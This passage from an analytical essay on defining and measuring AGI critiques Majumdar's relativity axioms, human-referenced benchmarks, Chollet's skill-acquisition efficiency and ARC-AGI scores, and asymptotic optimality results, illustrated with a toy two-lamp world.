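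The usual reply is that real tasks aren't drawn uniformly from the set of all functions. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that critics have often argued this and concluded that the theorem has little bearing on practical machine learning. A uniform draw would almost always produce a function with no pattern. Photographs, sentences and machines have a lot of structure, and one method can exploit the same structure in many tasks.

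I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence. The theorem doesn't favour specialists, because under a uniform average they do no better than other algorithms. To show that a specialist wins, we have to say which tasks matter, and then the theorem no longer applies. Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this when they write that an algorithm wins by fitting its target problem, but a target can be broad. Even if no algorithm is best at everything, one could still be very good at nearly everything people want done.

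Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument doesn't rely on the theorem. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost nothing to each, so one that concentrates on a few should outperform it. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a short multiplication program handles infinitely many problems, and G uses the same rule (change switches if the wrong lamp comes on) for all four lamp tasks. Some tasks do compete for resources, and the paper cites evidence that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. It concludes that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but it describes a trade-off between breadth and peak performance, which has nothing to do with whether a system's goals are fixed.

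Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. The fraction is indeed tiny. A memory of 1,000 bits, for example, can distinguish at most 2^1,000 of the 2^1,024 ways to label 1,024 points yes or no, or about one in 17 million. But the same is true of any physical system, and nearly all of the missing functions are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. Counting all functions equally also assumes the uniform distribution that was in dispute.

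The reply leaves open which distribution to use instead. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend favouring short programs, where "short" depends on the information the learner already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play for someone who has memorised it, but not for someone who has never heard of it. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. This is a reasonable account of what a learner should expect, but it doesn't settle which tasks an evaluator should count, since a task can be easy to describe and of no interest to anyone.

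### Majumdar's nine axioms

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* makes the choice of distribution part of its definition of AGI. An agent counts as AGI only relative to a task family, a distribution, a scoring rule and a budget, and it must satisfy nine axioms.

Breadth requires an agent to reach a pass mark on all but a small share of tasks. Adaptivity requires it to reach a pass mark after limited practice within a task. Transfer requires practice on earlier tasks to raise its average score on new ones by a set amount. Compositionality requires that an agent that can do two tasks separately can usually do them in combination with a reasonable amount of resources. Robustness requires that small changes to a task rarely lower the score by much.

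The remaining four cover autonomy, tool use, calibration (the agent's confidence should match its success rate) and obedience to constraints. Autonomy is the most relevant to goals, because the agent must succeed at goals drawn from a list it didn't choose. F can do this only if nearly all the goals on the list involve lighting lamp A.

Some of the axioms exclude agents because they already perform too well. One requires tools to raise the agent's average score by a set amount, which is impossible if the agent scores close to 1 without them. An agent that starts with every skill it needs has the same problem with the transfer requirement.

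Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. If the pass mark is between the two scores, the agent has breadth under the first distribution but not the second. F, for example, passes if only lamp A tasks come up and fails if only lamp B tasks do.

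But doing one task well doesn't guarantee transfer, calibration or the benefits of tools, so the proof establishes the result only for breadth, not for all nine axioms together. The gap is easy to repair. If an agent satisfies all nine axioms under one distribution but falls below the pass mark on at least one task, moving all the probability to that task means the agent no longer satisfies breadth.

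Majumdar also concludes that no test of generality based on a minimum average score can hold across all distributions. This doesn't follow from the theorem behind it, which correctly states that an agent's lowest average under any distribution over a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task. G's worst score is 0.9, so it averages at least 0.9 however we weight the four lamp tasks. The theorem shows that guaranteeing a minimum average for every distribution amounts to scoring agents by their worst task. In a large and varied family of tasks, there may be no agent that does well by that standard, but this has to be proved for that family.

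### How fragile is generality?

Majumdar describes the next theorem as showing that arbitrarily small shifts in the task distribution can destroy an agent's generality, provided the agent fails at least one task. That would be a serious problem for any definition based on coverage, since nobody knows the exact distribution of real tasks.

The proof moves a share η of the probability from the original distribution to a single failing task. If the agent's original failure rate is *f*, its new failure rate is

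(1 − η) · *f* + η

Suppose the breadth axiom allows a failure rate of 10 per cent and the agent's actual rate is 4 per cent. The new rate exceeds 10 per cent only if η is more than 0.06/0.96, or 6.25 per cent. Majumdar's formal statement is weaker than the description because it requires η to exceed the whole permitted failure rate, here 10 per cent, so η cannot be arbitrarily small under either threshold.

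The calculation in fact guarantees that this agent's failure rate can't rise above 10 per cent if a change in the distribution alters the probability of every set of tasks by at most 6 percentage points. Arbitrarily small shifts can push an agent over that limit only if it is already exactly at it. In general, the further an agent's failure rate is below the limit, the larger the shift it can withstand, which is more useful for an evaluator to know than the published claim.

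The theorem on robustness contains a similar mistake. It states that the robustness axiom fails if a change to the tasks lowers the agent's score too far on any positive share of them. But the axiom allows such drops on a limited share of tasks. If the limit is 5 per cent, a change that lowers the score too far on 1 per cent of tasks is within it. The proof works only if the limit is zero.

Majumdar's theorem on transfer compares an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks with its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The expected gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information about the particular practice tasks the agent has absorbed. With 10,000 tasks and *I* = 50, the expected gap is at most 0.1. The result is standard and correct. It implies that practice scores are good evidence of wider ability when *I* is small, because the gap is then small.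 Majumdar mistakenly concludes that they are poor evidence in that case.

An appendix gives a different bound on how much practice can help, but this one is false. It limits the benefit according to how much information the practice tasks contain about the particular new task. If tasks are drawn independently, that information is zero, so the bound implies that practice can never help. But if the wiring in the lamp world is always crossed and only the target varies, an agent that has learned this from practice scores 1.0 on a new task, while G without practice scores 0.9. Practice helps here even though the practice tasks contain no information about the next target. If the bound were true, no agent could satisfy Majumdar's own transfer axiom.

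### Can anyone certify generality?

Two further theorems concern whether an evaluator can find out that an agent is general. In the first, the evaluator watches the agent attempt a random sample of tasks and has to decide whether it meets the definition under the unknown distribution. Majumdar argues that for any sample size and any decision rule, there are two distributions that an evaluator using that rule cannot tell apart better than chance, even though the agent is general under only one of them.

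If the permitted failure rate is 10 per cent, the proof uses a task that the agent fails, which never comes up under the first distribution and comes up more than 10 per cent of the time under the second. These distributions are easy to tell apart, because the chance that 100 random tasks from the second never include the failing one is less than 1 in 37,000. A weaker version of the theorem does hold, because no finite sample can reliably separate a failure rate of exactly 10 per cent from one slightly above it. Every exam with a pass mark has this problem, but an evaluator can still distinguish a failure rate of 4 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

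The undecidability theorem, that no program can correctly classify every agent, depends on Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever and properties that depend only on a program's behaviour. Majumdar's setting doesn't clearly meet either condition.

The budget causes the first difficulty. In the two-lamp world, a checker can run any agent on all four tasks, stop it if it exceeds a time limit, and score it. If the agent uses random bits, the checker can try every possible sequence, since the agent only has time to read a limited number of bits. The checker always finishes and is always right about breadth. With infinitely many tasks, it can't try them all, but if it can compute their probabilities, it can test enough tasks to cover 99.9 per cent of the total probability. This gives the average score to within 0.001, and testing more tasks narrows the range further.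 Only agents whose average exactly equals the pass mark may remain undecided forever.

The transfer axiom raises a second difficulty. Majumdar counts two agents as behaving identically if they do the same things on each task taken separately. Two such agents could still differ in how much they gain from practice on earlier tasks, so one might satisfy the axiom while the other does not. Defining behaviour over sequences of tasks would fix this, but not the problem with the budget.

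*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* applies Rice's theorem to unbounded inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem to the class of all finite hardware configurations. Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite systems of every size at once, so it doesn't rule out a checker for systems below one fixed size, although the check could take far too long to be practical.

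Majumdar also concludes that schemes for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying that it or its successor is general. But even if the undecidability theorem held, it would rule out only a certification method that works for every possible agent. An AI that designs its own successor needs to check only one agent, and it can choose a design that is easy to check.

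Majumdar is right that a claim of generality needs a stated task family, distribution, scoring rule and budget. However, the proofs don't establish the more striking claims about arbitrarily small shifts and the impossibility of certification.

### People as the yardstick

The most popular way to fill in these details is to compare systems with people. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. They base the target on adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the 50th percentile of these adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. An AGI must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks.

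This gives scores on very different tasks a common scale, which real tests need even though the lamp world did not. A score of 70 per cent on a translation test is hard to compare directly with 70 per cent on a physics test, but we can compare both with what skilled people achieve. The task distribution is much less definite. Morris and colleagues observe that an earlier human-based definition left open "what tasks?" and "which people?", but their own use of "most" still requires someone to list the tasks and decide how finely to divide them. If arithmetic counts as one task and each style of poetry counts as another, a poet will look more general than an accountant because the list contains more poetry tasks.

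*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed. The categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

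GPT-5 scored the full 10 per cent in mathematics and in reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories, a difference that can't be seen from its total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that their examples are specific to English.

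*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores a different remedy, comparing models under a range of averaging exponents. We raise each score to a power *p*, take the mean, and raise the result to 1/*p*. Lower values of *p* penalise weak spots more heavily. For GPT-5's published scores, *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean of 57 per cent, and *p* = 0.5 gives about 49 per cent. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. By that measure, R beats F by 0.5 to 0 in the two-lamp world, because F scores zero on B-straight. Under different measures, F has tied with R, beaten it and lost to it on the same four tasks with the same equal weights.

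In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning and social cognition. They propose to rank a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, without combining the results into a single total. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and that a system weak in any one could not match the generality of human intelligence.

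If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true number would be higher, but many people would still fail the test. Someone who is better than half of people at everything is unusually well-rounded, so the test requires more breadth than many humans have.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the "well-educated adult" standard with a clearly specified reference group and a long history of test construction. It also points out that the psychological theory was developed independently of any verdict on AI, but the choices of how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a pass were not made independently of one. Anyone who announces a result should therefore disclose those choices.

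Differences in definition can have large effects on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of experts whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target also requires people to put the machines to work, which accounts for some of the 69-year difference. But wording alone can move forecasts for the same target by 10 to 15 years.

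Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on human abilities is inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. This is mostly a dispute about the word "general", since a system that can do nearly everything people can do has broad coverage of human tasks whatever we call it. The objection is stronger as a warning that the definition leaves out abilities people lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems already have such abilities, for example perceiving their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A system could be extremely capable at these tasks without that counting toward its generality.

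Human-based definitions also tend to measure what a system can do rather than what it chooses to do. Morris and colleagues ask for the potential to perform a task, and Burnell and colleagues treat a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, as a separate subject. The difference matters for an agent with a private goal, such as F, which never tries to light lamp B. F covers only two of the four lamp tasks, though it has the skill for all four. It is therefore half as general as G if we judge it by its actions, but equally general if we judge it by its abilities.

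## What changes when intelligence is measured as efficiency at learning new skills?

A system can cover a long list of tasks because it learns quickly, or because its developers prepared a solution for every item on the list. Measuring coverage does not distinguish these two systems, though only the quick learner is likely to cope with a new task. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

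Chollet proposes to measure intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is the skill a system gains on new tasks relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. By this measure, playing chess well is not enough to show intelligence. A strong human player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other hard things. A chess program may be just as strong only because its programmers worked out in advance how it should play, in which case Chollet would credit the intelligence to the programmers.

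### Separating the learner from the program it writes

Legg and Hutter's agent is a single rule that both learns and acts. Chollet divides these roles between an intelligent system, which learns and writes skill programs, and the skill programs, which act. If a company trains a neural network to play a video game, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system and the finished network is a skill program. A skill program can have a working memory to keep track of a game, but it is a frozen copy of what the system could do at one moment.

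A task consists of a current state, a rule that produces situations (such as positions on a chessboard), a rule that scores each response and returns feedback, and a rule that updates the state after each response. The feedback may reveal the whole score, part of it or nothing.

Training repeats a cycle. The task produces a situation, and the system writes a skill program without seeing that situation. The program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates itself. When training ends, the system writes a final program and takes no further part. Evaluation runs that program on a separate series of situations. The program's skill is its expected total score, and it counts as solving the task if that score exceeds a threshold set by the evaluator. In the two-lamp world, training could be a few practice presses, and the final program could be "always press the right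 switch".

All this assumes that the system is trying to write programs that score well. Chollet says he does "not attempt to model why" it should. The formalism therefore does not represent private goals. On a lamp B task, F would write a program that lights lamp A, and the evaluator would record a failure to learn. This matters for whether anyone can state a clash between goals and generality in these terms.

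### Counting knowledge in bits

Chollet measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H. He also needs relative complexity, H(*x* | *y*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y* as input. A million random digits have a complexity of several million bits, but their complexity relative to the same digits in reverse order is tiny, because a short program can reverse them.

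The yardstick for each task is Sol, the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation. If S₀ is the system before training, its priors are

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

A system's priors for a task are the share of the solution that it already has at the start. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a built-in encyclopaedia does not raise a system's priors for a puzzle about coloured squares unless it helps to solve the puzzle.

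Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training:

E = Σ [H(Sol | S*ₜ*) − H(Sol | S*ₜ*, data*ₜ*)] / H(Sol), summed over every step *t*

Here S*ₜ* is the system at step *t*, and data*ₜ* is the situation, response and feedback at that step. Whether data counts as new depends on the learner. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 steps of a 100-step lesson, the other 90 add nothing to its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

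The last quantity is generalisation difficulty. Let Train be the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the training situations. Then

D = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol)

Chollet's text describes this difficulty as the fraction of the solution that Train and the initial system explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained, which also fits the rest of his argument. If the simplest program that works in training also works in evaluation, the difficulty is zero. This happens in the four lamp tasks when practice and evaluation use the same target and wiring. No agent can then score above zero on them, however quickly it learns the wiring, because evaluation contains nothing new to adapt to.

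### The formula and an example

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks as

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(*C*) · D / (P + E)]

where the sum runs over every course of training *C*, which he calls a curriculum, that brings the system up to the threshold. For each such curriculum, we divide the difficulty by the priors plus the experience, then multiply by the probability Pr(*C*) that the curriculum occurs. We add up the results, multiply by the threshold skill θ and by the value ω that the evaluator places on reaching it, and average over the tasks. In ordinary language, a system is intelligent if it needs little knowledge and little practice to become good at worthwhile tasks that differ from what it practised. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

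For illustration, suppose a task's shortest solution is 100 bits long, ω and θ are both 1, and there is only one possible curriculum. Two systems, a novice and an expert, reach the same skill level on the task.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 20 bits, so P = 0.2 | 80 bits, so P = 0.8 |
| Experience | 30 bits, so E = 0.3 | 10 bits, so E = 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | D = 0.6 | D = 0.1 |
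| **Score** | **0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2** | **0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11** |

The novice scores almost 11 times as high as the expert, but an employer who wanted the task done would have no reason to prefer the novice. If the novice reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.6.

Priors lower the expert's score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the difficulty. A system that starts with 80 of the 100 bits can be missing at most 20, so its difficulty can't exceed 0.2, and with 10 bits of experience its score can't exceed about 0.22. A system with the whole solution built in scores zero because its difficulty is zero.

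### The shortest rule that fits the past

Although Occam's razor recommends simple rules, the simplest program that succeeds in training can fail on new data. Chollet measures difficulty by how badly that program falls short, and defends the idea with an example of three points on a line. The training data are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if *x* is greater than 0". The new point, −0.1, is labelled true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75.

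Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future conflicts with compressing past behaviour. The shortest program for the training data leaves out everything those data did not require, some of which may be useful later. In a footnote, he imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most candy so far, and who would be badly prepared for life.

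Part of this is certainly right. Adding requirements can never make the shortest adequate program shorter, so preparing a program for new situations may take extra bits. Something similar happens in the lamp world if the wiring is always straight and the display shows lamp A throughout training but lamp B throughout evaluation. The shortest program with a perfect training score ignores the display and always presses the left switch, exactly as F does, and it scores 0 in evaluation. A program that reads the display, as G does, is longer and scores 1.0.

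However, the three points don't show that optimising for past performance harms generalisation, because the short rule and the nearest-point program both label the two training points correctly. The mistake here comes from choosing between them by length, but if the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been the correct one. Solomonoff induction also prefers short programs, but it doesn't rely only on the shortest.

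The example is also about the length of programs and does not cover a system that optimises for future results. Such a system has a good reason to keep information it does not need yet, just as a child who wanted as much candy as possible over a lifetime would do well to learn to read.

Case and Danger offer some practical evidence in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that compression can help with unfamiliar problems. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress the data it is given. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a successor to a test that Chollet designed, and used about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. But AlexNot also has built-in pattern-matchers and keeps a range of possible answers, so we can't tell from its score how well the single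 shortest program would do.

### Objections to the measure

The most obvious objection is that the score, like universal intelligence, is uncomputable and depends on the reference machine, whose choice can matter a lot when a solution is only 100 bits long. Chollet accepts that measuring priors in full is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and can reach the same skill on the same tasks, then checking which needs less experience. This avoids calculating the score but rules out many comparisons people want to make, such as between a child and a language model.

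The evaluator also chooses the tasks, the thresholds and the values. Chollet calls the values subjective and holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope, much as Majumdar does for generality. That is reasonable, but it means that measuring efficiency does not replace measuring breadth. If one student can learn only French and another can learn any language just as easily, they get the same score when the comparison covers only tasks both can learn. To call the second student more general, we still have to count the languages each can learn.

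Built-in skill counts against a system because the formula measures learning, and a built-in solution involves none. This is reasonable if we want to predict how a system will handle tasks its developers did not foresee. It is less satisfactory when the system acquired its knowledge by learning, because the score then depends on when we start counting. Suppose the expert began with 20 bits of priors and learned the other 60 in earlier training. Counting that training, it has 20 bits of priors and 70 bits of experience. The difficulty, measured from the earlier starting point, might be 0.6. Its score would then be 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, six times the 0.11 it gets if we start later. For a language model, the evaluator has to decide whether the system is the untrained network or the trained one.

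The formula also has a technical problem, because it measures priors against one particular solution, the shortest. The novice's priors and experience supply only 50 of that solution's 100 bits, so it must have passed by luck or with a different program, which might even have been built in from the start. For example, a lock might accept either of two unrelated random passwords, one 100 bits long and one 120, after a training phase that reveals nothing about either. A system with the longer password built in opens the lock without learning anything. But it contains no information about the shorter password, so the task's difficulty for it is close to 1, its priors and experience are close to 0, and its score is enormous. Measuring priors against whichever adequate solution the system comes closest to having would fix this case but would make the definition more complicated.

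Finally, the formula counts information but not computing power, time, energy or risk. A system that learns from three examples after a month of calculation scores the same as one that learns from them in a second. Chollet mentions all four as possible additions for particular uses.

### From the formula to ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), rather than trying to calculate the formula for real systems. ARC keeps experience low and limits the knowledge a solver needs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, an unstated rule changes one grid into the other, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker must work out the rule and has three attempts to draw the correct result for a new grid. Of the original 1,000 puzzles, 200 stayed private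 so that developers could not prepare for them.

ARC's puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are thought to have from birth or soon after: an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, plus basic number and geometry. They do not use words or learned symbols such as arrows. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so ARC measures how many unfamiliar tasks a test-taker can solve with very limited practice. It does not measure priors or generalisation difficulty. Chollet acknowledged this, and added that the puzzles might allow unintelligent shortcuts and that nobody had yet shown that scores predict anything outside the test.

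In 2019, François Chollet thought that no existing machine learning method could make meaningful progress on ARC. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 private puzzles for final scoring, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the private set rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and that four teams passed 85 per cent. The winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says that its system used open-source AI and had no internet access. A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and no pretraining, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

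ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency directly. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scorers divide a human player's number of actions on each level by the AI's and square the result to get the level's score, which has a maximum of 1. The human is the second best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent.

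At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to its provider, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal gives these results from December:

| Model | Standard software | Provider's adapter |
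|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The software around a model, or harness, determines what the model can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI found that these two features roughly tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

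Whether such a score is fair depends on what the harness contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software designed for the benchmark. His formula supports this distinction. A harness is part of the system before training, so any knowledge of the games built into it counts as priors, whereas a general ability to remember adds few relevant bits. A forgetful system must also relearn the same facts, which adds to its experience.

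Game-specific help can produce high scores that do not carry over to other games. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. More general methods can also raise scores a great deal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99 per cent on the public games this way, without changes to the models.

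The best systems now learn these games in as few actions as good human players. That shows efficient use of experience, which is only one part of Chollet's formula. The score doesn't account for what a model learned from text and code before the test, although Chollet wrote in 2019 that evaluators should not use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. It also leaves out the computing a model does between actions, though ARC Prize publishes the cost separately. GPT-6 Astra's result with the standard harness cost about $26,000.

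ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score on its games as proof of AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require solvers to come up with new ideas.

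## What does low regret across many environments and goals guarantee?

An agent's regret on a task is how far its score falls below the best score any agent could get if it knew in advance which task it faced. Chollet's measure is instead based on how little help an agent needs to learn the task.

In the two-lamp world, an agent that knows the wiring never presses the wrong switch, so the best possible score is 1.0 on all four tasks. The table gives the regret of F, G, R and a fourth agent that behaves like G but tosses a coin to choose its first press.

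| Task | F (always wants lamp A) | G (pursues the target shown) | R (presses at random) | G with a random first press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-straight | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A-crossed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B-straight | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B-crossed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Average regret** | **0.5** | **0.05** | **0.5** | **0.05** |
| **Worst-case regret** | **1.0** | **0.1** | **0.5** | **0.05** |

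Average regret ranks agents in the same order as their average scores, so it also requires a distribution over tasks. Worst-case regret is an agent's largest regret on any task and requires no distribution. By this standard, F is the worst of the four agents because it gets nothing on B-straight.

No agent can have zero regret on all four tasks. For a given target, no first press is right under both wirings, so an agent's regrets on the two tasks add up to at least 0.1, and one of them must be at least 0.05. The coin toss has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.05, which is therefore the lowest possible.

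This limit comes from not knowing the wiring, and it applies to every agent, whether or not it optimises anything. A proof that optimisers can't reach zero regret would therefore be an argument against optimisers only if some other agent could do better.

Worst-case regret also depends heavily on which tasks we include. Suppose we add the lamp worlds with the misleading display, which shows B when the target is A, and the agent can see the lamps but not its score. The agent then can't tell an honest display from a misleading one. Every step that lights lamp B is right in one case and wrong in the other, so no agent can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. R achieves 0.5 by pressing at random, so no agent does better than R by this standard.

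### Learning to act well in any computable environment

A wrong press in the lamp world wastes only one step. If a wrong first press instead blew a fuse and no lamp ever lit again, every agent's worst-case regret would be at least 0.5. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that no agent can guarantee bounded regret across environments with many different traps of this kind.

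Asymptotic optimality, the criterion that Leike turned to when universal intelligence proved too dependent on the reference machine, is more forgiving. It compares the agent's expected future reward with the best that any agent could expect from the same point onwards, so it ignores losses the agent can no longer undo. The rewards are discounted and rescaled to give a value between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions:

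- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two values shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.
- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. It can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof starts with a world that has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives none. If the agent chooses "down" for a run that covers a quarter of its discounted future, it loses a quarter of the discounted reward it could have received. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually stop making such runs.

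The second world is the same until the agent has made its last long run. After that, one more long run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the reward. From then on, it gets a value of at most 0.5, although at least 0.75 is always available.

Their abstract states that no agent can satisfy the strong version, but the proof relies on the agent being deterministic. To build the second world, we have to know when the agent will make its last long run. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* never makes a last attempt, even though it explores less and less often.

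Cohen and colleagues use this loophole to construct Inq, a randomised agent strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, since some discoveries take many steps in a row. The total amount it can expect to learn is finite, so its chance of exploring shrinks to zero. By then, it can predict the results of any course of action well enough to choose the best. The proof requires that the agent does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages.

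No agent with this guarantee, including Inq, can run on a computer. Lattimore and Hutter give a short proof for deterministic agents that covers even the weak version of the guarantee. If a program can compute the agent's next action, another program can run an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never gets any reward, while an agent that always chose a different action would get the maximum.

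An agent that we can't compute can achieve the weak version, at least under the usual kind of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's example keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history, with occasional bursts of random exploration that get longer over time. But they also show that no deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. Leike later proved that, under a condition on the horizon, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent can be limit-computable, which means that a program's repeated guesses about the agent's next action eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled.

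These results are less discouraging than they look, because the environment that defeats a computable agent has to contain a copy of the agent, or something equally complex, and use it to work against the agent. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the world is not generally adversarial in this way, and that a randomised program can achieve the weak version in large but narrower classes of environments. The proof uses only one fact about the agent, that a program can compute its actions, so it applies equally to a paperclip maximiser and a machine with no goals.

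### Curiosity and traps

Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for falling into a trap. As Lattimore and Hutter note, an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" is optimal from then on, because no other agent could do better from there. An agent that destroys itself on the first step therefore satisfies strong asymptotic optimality.

The guarantee also makes such an outcome likely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens to it or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation.

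The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it stops trying some course of action after ten attempts. Another computable environment is identical except that the eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well there too, and it can't tell the two environments apart without making the eleventh attempt. The same argument applies to every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is about 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

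One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

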